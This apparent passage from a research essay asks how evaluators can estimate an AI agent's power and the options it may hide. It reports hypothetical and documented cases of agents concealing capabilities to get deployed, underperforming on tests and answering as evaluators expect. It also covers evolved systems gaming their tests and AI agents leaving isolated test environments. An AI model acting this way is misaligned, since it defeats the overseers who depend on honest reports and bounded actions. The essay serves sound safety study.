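- Raise the right arm, then push the door 100 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot commits to a task with its first movement, so the arm it raises shows which task it expects to be easier. The evaluator repeats the offer with every k from 0 to 99. If p is 0.7, an optimal robot raises its right arm for every k up to 69 and its left arm from 70 onwards. She divides the switching point, 70, by 100 to get p. She needs to see only the first movement each time, so the robot never has to touch the door.

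For a robot that is not optimal, the switching point may be off, and the theorem limits the error:

|estimated p − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each push adds two simple goals to the sequence and raising an arm adds one, so a sequence with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. If δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth. Because the error shrinks as 1/√n, ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times the depth. Even for a poor agent with δ = 0.9, the error bound is about 0.015 after 10,000 pushes.

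Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve goals of greater depth n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

The theorem has exceptions that matter for a power score. If an agent is competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action, an evaluator can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy. An evaluator can also miss rare transitions. If the door opened once in 1,000 pushes, an optimal robot would make the same choices as one that thought the door never opened, unless the tasks involved at least 693 pushes. Yet if pushing has no downside and the robot has plenty of time, that door is almost as useful to it as one that always opens.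 The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible moves, such as leaving the building for good, which may be the ones an evaluator cares about most.

### What later work adds

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, the theorem would have to cover a robot that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise and then does its best at the chosen task. The robot would succeed half the time at every such pair of tasks, so its failure rate would be at most 1/2, but its choices would reveal nothing.

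Cifuentes also simplifies the queries. "At most 69 openings in 100 pushes" covers a vast number of possible sequences, and the agent has to weigh them all. Comparing a run of successes with a run of failures is enough. Suppose an optimal robot would rather try for three openings in a row than for one failure, but would rather try for one failure than for four openings in a row. Then p³ is at least 1 − p, and 1 − p is at least p⁴, so p lies between 0.68 and 0.73. With these queries, the error for a deterministic agent shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

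However, no realistic agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent of a simple kind is not optimal, it does far worse than the best policy on some goal, however generous a failure rate the evaluator allows. They therefore certify transitions one at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on the transition being tested. For small δ, the error is on the order of 1/n plus δ. A related theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) shows that an agent competent on a particular distribution of tasks encodes a partial model.

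An agent with a single goal reveals much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, suppose that an observer first considers all transition probabilities equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. With N states and m actions, she gains exactly N·log₂ m bits of information about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, she gains about 46 bits but has 1,900 unknown probabilities to estimate.

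A few well-chosen goals can still be enough to recover an accurate model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers models from Q-values, an agent's estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. In one experiment, an agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm and was trained on goals that concerned only the fingertip's position. Four such goals were enough to recover an accurate model of the arm. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This supports the hope that a more capable agent would be easier to read, at least if it cooperates.

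### Options the evaluator cannot name

Each query about the door names a state, an action and an outcome, so the evaluator never asks about lifting the ceiling panel if her list of actions omits it. The procedure corrects the probabilities in her model but doesn't add the missing actions or states. The certification method of Lu and colleagues requires even more, because it checks the agent's choices against the true transition probability, which an evaluator who has overlooked the hatch can't supply.

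She can do better if she knows every command the robot can send to its motors and lacks only some of the places they lead to. (The following extension is original.) Suppose one command takes the robot through the hatch. For that command, the procedure will give a probability close to zero for every place on her list. Since the true probabilities add up to 1, she can conclude that the command leads to a place not on her list.

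She can also ask about unlisted places in general, by offering these tasks:

- Raise the left arm, then get heads on one toss of a coin.
- Raise the right arm, then eventually reach a place that is not on her list.

The robot raises its right arm if it knows about the hatch and its left arm if it knows of no unlisted place. The query doesn't mention any commands, so it covers long sequences that the evaluator could never test one by one, like the forty joystick moves that overwrite Pac-Man's memory. If the robot raises its right arm, she can add a fourth exit with an unknown destination, which increases her score to 4/5.

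But the robot may divide the world more finely than she does. If it treats the doormat as a separate place from the corridor, it will raise its right arm in every room, and she will learn nothing about the ceiling. If she asks only about unlisted places outside the building, she will miss any unlisted option inside it, such as control of the building's computers. To ask a useful question, she needs some idea of what she is missing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises the related but harder question of whether two models that make identical predictions must have variables that translate into each other. If not, an agent might have an option that no combination of the evaluator's concepts describes.

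She might try to avoid the problem by stating goals in terms of what the robot's camera shows. Cifuentes points out that an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. If the garden and the courtyard look identical through the camera, the robot can achieve every goal about images without knowing which door leads to which.

Another approach is to examine the agent's internal workings with probes, small programs trained to predict some fact about the world from the activity inside a network. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this may find knowledge their own method misses, for instance in an agent that has a good model but plans badly. However, the researcher has to choose which fact an ordinary probe looks for. Other methods find patterns without a target chosen in advance, but someone still has to interpret them.

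The evaluator also cannot confirm that the theorem applies, because to measure δ she has to compare the robot with the best policy in the true environment. If she thinks nothing can reach the roof, a robot that never goes there looks optimal to her. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, and recovers that model, accurate or not. This variant comes closer to what she needs for knowledge-relative power, though she would still have to find out whether the robot's plans would work.

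### Estimating power from behaviour

The evaluator might instead skip the model and measure how much the agent's actions affect what happens next. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, do this for language models that act by writing text, such as commands to a web browser. They estimate what they call effective empowerment:

effective empowerment = average of I(A; S′ | s) over the states s that the agent visits

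A is the agent's action and S′ is a state it reaches a random number of steps later. Unlike ordinary empowerment, this measure depends on how the agent actually chooses its actions.

Counting outcomes would not work with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state. Song and colleagues therefore convert observations and actions into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. They then train networks to pick the observation that actually followed out of a set that also contains observations from other runs. The networks do this once given only the present observation, and once given the action as well. The estimate is how much the action improves their performance.

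The method doesn't need a list of goals or rewards, although Song and colleagues gave the agents goals to make them act in varied ways. In a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, they could also calculate the right answers directly. The method's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those answers.

They also found that an agent's effective empowerment falls when it reasons less. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi and from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid. The rules of the puzzles had not changed, so the maximum available control was the same. In larger puzzles, the agents also used a smaller share of that maximum.

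On realistic tasks the results were mixed. Song and colleagues ran four language models on four kinds of simulated website. On three of them, models with higher estimates tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller models got higher estimates because they made up invalid requests and received a variety of error messages.

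A Qwen model scored high on a simulated copy of Reddit while doing poorly on its tasks. In 40% of its runs, it had left the simulation for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider the score artificially inflated as a result. But the result is encouraging for an evaluator worried about missing options, because the estimate rose in response to an option outside the test's design.

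They also modified a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o with a short memory did this in 137 of 182 runs. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and about −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True values cannot be negative, but the approximation can. A monitor could use such jumps to flag moments when an agent gains power, even if nobody had listed logging in as something to watch for.

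The method works only if the agent uses its options, however. Suppose a robot can reach any of eight places with certainty, so its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In tests it goes to two of them equally often. Each action has a certain outcome, so H(S|A) is zero, and

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The other six places add nothing to the estimate. If the robot went to one of them in one run out of 100, the estimate would rise only to about 1.1 bits. More runs of the same kind would make the estimate of 1 bit more precise but no closer to 3. An evaluator who computed POWER from the two places she had seen would get 2/3 instead of 8/9. If the robot went to the same place every time, its effective empowerment would be zero, however many other places it could reach.

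### Asking the agent

If the robot understands language, the evaluator can ask it whether there is another way out, but she then has to decide whether to believe the answer. The general problem is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that show which events affect which others, what an agent observes when it makes a decision, and what it is rewarded for. A variable is latent for the developers if they do not observe it directly. They may lack the right instrument, or they may have the same data as the agent but be unable to interpret it. For example, a drone and its operator might receive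 the same cloud of points from the drone's laser scanner, but only the drone can tell what objects the points represent.

An agent's answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that for a capable enough agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. An honest and capable robot would therefore solve the evaluator's problem, at least for questions she knows how to ask. But it is hard to train the robot to be honest when she can reward only the answers that look right to her.

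Suppose she trains the robot in 1,000 rooms by asking whether each has an exit besides its doors. She checks the walls but never the ceiling, and in 50 rooms the only hidden exit is a ceiling hatch. A robot that honestly reports each hatch earns 950 rewards, while one that predicts what she will believe says "no" in those 50 rooms and earns all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of agent an evaluation simulator, and prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that is optimal in all circumstances will be one.

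A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict, given what it observes, differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator checked everything but made random mistakes in 50 rooms, the robot could not predict which ones, and honest answers would still earn the most reward on average.

If she therefore trained the robot only in rooms that she had checked completely, an honest robot and an evaluation simulator would both earn 1,000 rewards, and training would not favour either. They would first differ in a room where she had missed something. Friedl and colleagues prove that if she would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and her training method doesn't favour any one of several equally capable agents, it may produce the simulator. This is the impossibility result in their title. Under these conditions she can't be certain of getting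 an honest robot, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of getting the simulator. It also leaves open methods that examine more than behaviour, such as those that look at the agent's internal workings.

The theorem about learnable mistakes depends on strong assumptions. It requires an agent that is optimal in all circumstances, which real agents are not, and a weaker robot might never learn that the evaluator ignores ceilings. The theorem also assumes that an answer affects nothing except the reward. If the evaluator would nail the panel shut on hearing about the hatch, the robot has another reason to keep quiet, which the theorem leaves out. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent share variables and have unambiguous names for them. An evaluator who has never thought of hatches does not meet this condition.

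### When the two sides picture different games

Whether an agent conceals an option depends partly on what it thinks the evaluator can see. Game theorists usually assume that all the players know which game they are playing, and know that the others know it. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. A MAID, or multi-agent influence diagram, is an influence diagram with several decision makers. The paper's formalism contains one correct diagram, several that players might believe are correct, and each player's beliefs about which diagram is correct and what the others believe.

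In a hypothetical example, a person tests an AI system that has a 10% chance of being highly capable. She can see its capabilities directly and wants to know whether it reports them honestly. The system thinks she can see only what it shows her and that she will reject a highly capable system. It wants her to deploy it, so it hides its capabilities. She notices the lie and rejects the system. Neither the person nor the system would have predicted this outcome from their own understanding of the game.

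The evaluator of the room believes that she and the robot can both see every exit, but the robot knows that she has missed a hatch. An outside theorist could draw the evaluator's diagram and the robot's, and calculate that the robot will keep quiet. The evaluator cannot, because her diagram has no hatch and she assigns zero probability to any diagram that has one.

### Three reasons an option stays hidden

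The simplest reason an agent may not reveal an option is that the evaluator didn't ask about it. If she asks how many doors there are, an honest robot answers "three" without mentioning options that aren't doors. She can reduce this problem with broader questions and more varied goals.

The agent may also be unable to explain the option to the evaluator. A program trained to play Pac-Man might use the forty-move trick without being able to describe it. A robot that can talk might describe its plan accurately to someone who lacks the physics to understand it, like Yudkowsky's tenth-century evaluator. Watching the agent or examining its internal workings may help in such cases, since the agent has no reason to resist.

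An agent that conceals an option understands the question and has a reason to mislead the evaluator. It can do so on all three routes, by raising the wrong arm, using only two of its eight exits, or saying there is no other way out. If it behaves in every test as an optimal robot without the hatch would, Richens and colleagues' procedure will return the model the agent is pretending to have. Researchers have found that current language models can deliberately underperform on tests.

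An option missing from the robot's report makes the evaluator's score misleading only if the robot knows about that option. If the robot honestly reports every exit it knows, her score will match its knowledge-relative power, even if neither of them has noticed the loose grating. The robot cannot use the grating until it discovers it. If the robot conceals the hatch, her score will be too low, because the robot can use the hatch whenever it likes.

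If an agent conceals a real option, the evaluator leaves it out of her model, which can only lower the agent's score or leave it unchanged. An agent could raise its score by claiming an option it does not have, but the evaluator can ask for a demonstration. An agent that expects her to restrict powerful systems also has no reason to make such a claim.

The robot has most reason to hide the options that she would otherwise take away. Suppose she locks all but one of the exits she knows about. If the robot has told her about the hatch, it has one exit left and a power of 1/2. If it has kept the hatch secret, it has two exits left and a power of 2/3. Her score is 1/2 in both cases, so concealing the hatch now makes her score too low by 1/6.

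How much she learns from a "no" depends on how often agents conceal their options. Suppose she thinks that one robot in ten knows of an exit she has missed. If such robots always told her, a "no" would rule out that this robot knows of one. If half of them concealed it, a "no" would lower the probability from 10% to about 5.3%. If they all concealed it, the probability would stay at 10%, however many times she asked. A "yes" is much more useful, because the robot can show her the hatch and she can add it to her model.

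## How often designers have missed options that a system then used

A system can conceal an option from its evaluator only if the evaluator has missed it. The best-documented early cases of missed options come from evolutionary search, a method that imitates natural selection and involves no understanding of the problem. A computer generates many candidate designs at random, measures how well each one performs, and fills the next generation with altered copies of the better ones.

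### Physical effects that the model lacked

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used this method to design a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. The output had to settle at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson used 100 cells of a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a string of bits. A clock to time the waves would have made the task easy, but he allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

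A string of 1,800 bits set the wiring and function of the cells. Thompson began with 50 random strings. He loaded each into the real chip, played both tones, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly, judging by its output on an oscilloscope, which displays voltage over time.

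Thompson tested which cells the circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values and checking whether performance dropped. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one cell whose output was not connected to anything severely degraded the circuit. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

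The usual engineering model of such a chip treats each cell as a logic gate that influences others only through the wires. Suppose an evaluator used this model to score what a system could make the chip do by controlling the bits. Her list of actions would include all 2^1800 strings, including the successful one. But her model would treat the unconnected cells as irrelevant, and it is unreliable for loops of gates that run without a clock. Searching the model for longer would not help her, just as seeing the blueprint did not help Yudkowsky's tenth-century evaluator. Thompson notes that a complete model would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon, which is impractical. The evaluator would do better to try strings on the chip itself.

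Even then, her results might not carry over to other conditions. When Thompson loaded the circuit into another region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%. The circuit had evolved at about 31°C, and it made errors at 43°C and 23.5°C. Thompson was less surprised than this evaluator would have been, because he had wanted the search to use whatever the silicon could do.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a case in which the missing effect came from outside the circuit. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. He used ten transistors, no capacitors, and a board of electronic switches that could connect the transistors in any combination. Because transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, he also rewarded any strong output, even noise. Ten of his 20 runs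 produced a working oscillator.

Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed stable long enough during the two-millisecond measurement for the circuits to score well. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

An evaluator's model of the board would probably have included the transistors and switches but not the computers elsewhere in the laboratory, so no search within that model could have found the radio. It is less clear whether the evaluator could have built a better model. One of Layzell's earlier circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because it used the instrument as a path to ground. The circuit also worked in a simulation that included the oscilloscope as a simple resistance. But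 a simulation of the oscillators failed to oscillate, even though it included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected.

Bird and Layzell conclude that simulating the evolution of a new kind of sensor is practically impossible, because the experimenter has to specify in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the sensor. The oscilloscope example shows that a model can be easy to correct once someone knows what is missing.

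### Options that the designers had written themselves

An evaluator can also know all the rules and still miss something they allow. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned a reward while they were all out of the seekers' sight, and the seekers earned one otherwise. Both teams could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

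After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the shelter. The designers' movement rule let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent that gripped the box beneath it moved the box as well. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

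OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. However, the simulator's code contained everything needed to work them out. An evaluator could have had a complete model of the environment, but as with chess, it would have been too large to compute an exact score from. She would have had to rely on the strategies she had seen.

Suppose that after 300 million games, an evaluator calculates the POWER of a seeker shut out of a shelter, using goals that concern only whether it ends up inside or outside. With uniform rewards, she gives it 1/2 because she thinks it can only stay outside. If it could ride a box into the shelter, its true POWER is 2/3. A better search would correct her score without changing the model, but she would have to keep searching throughout the roughly 270 million games between the fourth stage and the fifth.

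She would also need to search at a large enough scale. In the standard setup, each update to the agents used 64,000 chunks of experience. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never learned to lock the ramps away. An evaluator who trained at a smaller scale to save money would have recorded fewer options, with no sign that any were missing.

The designers' fixes could also mislead an evaluator. According to Packt Hub, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run away endlessly if nothing penalised them for leaving the play area. The designers added such a penalty, but the hiders were still able to leave, so a score that averages over many goals should count running away as an option. Locking every box, by contrast, does remove an option from the seekers.

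### Options that exist only in a simulator

Stories like these are common among researchers who use evolutionary search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of them, but only some support the claim that power scores tend to be too low.

In one, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The search quickly produced near-perfect scores by using a braking force larger than the largest number the simulator could store. The simulator recorded this force as zero and scored the landing as gentle, but on a real carrier it would have been disastrous. An evaluator who used this simulator to score a real braking system would count an option that does not exist, like the door that was really a mural, and her score could be too high. Exploiting the same bug in a video game would be a real option for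 an agent whose whole environment was the game.

Other stories are mainly about badly chosen goals. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, so he rewarded them for their average speed. He got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. His simulator was right to allow falling, which is possible in the real world too, but average speed was a poor measure of walking.

A score can be too low when a move has an effect outside the rules. In one story, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a 1997 five-in-a-row tournament on an infinite board. One program made moves very far from the other pieces. Opposing programs tried to expand their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. The case fits Yudkowsky's claim that even simple games become rich domains when people play them on real machines. An evaluator who knew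 only the rules could have listed the distant move, but she wouldn't have known that it could crash an opponent's program.

### Tests that were not isolated

By 2026, developers were testing AI agents that could operate computers and look for security flaws, and several testers misjudged the boundaries of their own tests.

- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security evaluation that the company wrongly assumed was cut off from the internet, although one of its teams had seen signs to the contrary in late May.
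- OpenAI had also intended to keep the agents in that evaluation isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been in contact. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)
- In a separate statement, OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular, a security-testing company, believed its tests had no internet connection and that a target it had invented had no real counterpart, and was wrong about both.
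- The same statement covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which deliberately provided internet access and assumed that agents would keep to a simulated network, but some went beyond it.

The institute's testers knew that the agents could reach the internet, so a power score based on their knowledge could have included that option. They instead wrongly predicted what the agents would do.

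In the other cases, the score would have left out everything that the agents could reach beyond the test. Suppose an agent can end up in control of any one of 20 machines in a simulated network. With uniform rewards, the evaluator's score is 20/21, or about 0.95. If the agent can also reach a million real machines, her score is too low by less than 0.05, even though every machine she has missed belongs to someone outside the test. Empowerment would change much more, from about 4.3 bits to 19.9, if the real machines were counted.

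An evaluator would have needed a correct description of the test's connections, which she could not have found by searching a model that had no connections in it. For Irregular, checking whether the test machines could reach the internet might have been enough. An evaluator can also miss an option that her colleagues have seen. At OpenAI, some staff already had evidence that the assumption was wrong, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

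The upper limits that a narrow interface places on an agent's power rest on the same kind of assumption.

### Surprises without a denominator

None of this shows how often designers miss options. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on several mailing lists for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They had no reason to ask about experiments without surprises. The 90 submissions would mean that one experiment in ten produced a surprise if they came from 900 experiments, but only one in a thousand if they came from 90,000.

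The collection may also leave out many surprises. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers tend to treat these results as obstacles, fix the bug and move on, and that most of the stories in the collection had never been published. The collection also can't include options that nobody noticed. OpenAI's page on hide-and-seek says that agents "quite often" exploit an environment in unintended ways, but this is a judgement from experience, not a count.

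The existing figures measure other things. Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced working oscillators, but he and Bird do not say how many produced a radio. The AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the scope of its tests, two of them involving an OpenAI model, but OpenAI's statement does not say how many runs there were. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a second-hand summary of a METR report, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. That figure is a rate, but it leaves out unsuccessful runs and may include cheating by methods the testers already knew about.

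Hide-and-seek comes closest to giving a rate, since two of its six stages came after the point where the designers expected progress to stop. Quanta Magazine reports that the designers had predicted hiding, chasing and building forts, so ramps may have surprised them too. But this is a single environment, and it became famous partly because of the surprises. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to choose many environments without knowing the results, write down every option they expected, train strong agents in all of them, and count the options they had missed. None of the works described here did this.

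Some models did hold up, at least for as long as anyone tested them. After Sims corrected two errors in his simulated physics, his creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Programs that learn by playing against themselves have surpassed people at backgammon and Go using moves that the rules already allowed. Baker and colleagues expect no more than the six stages from their hide-and-seek world as it stands, though they had earlier expected only four.

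Other corrections failed. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model had not ruled out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search produced a result that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He first tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The population came to consist of organisms that did not replicate at all when they received the test's inputs, but replicated quickly elsewhere. He then varied the inputs, but organisms evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test by luck.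 His third attempt, which compared organisms with their ancestors during the main experiment, succeeded.

Ofria's organisms were short computer programs that could not know they were being tested, yet they appeared less capable in his test than they were. Thompson's search had no model of the chip, but it still found a use for cells that would appear disconnected on a circuit diagram. Random changes and selection were enough in both cases, so an evaluator cannot assume that her list of options is complete just because she is more intelligent than the system. These early experiments offer little evidence about how much more a capable agent would find, apart from the extra strategies that appeared when Baker and colleagues trained their agents for longer and on a larger scale.
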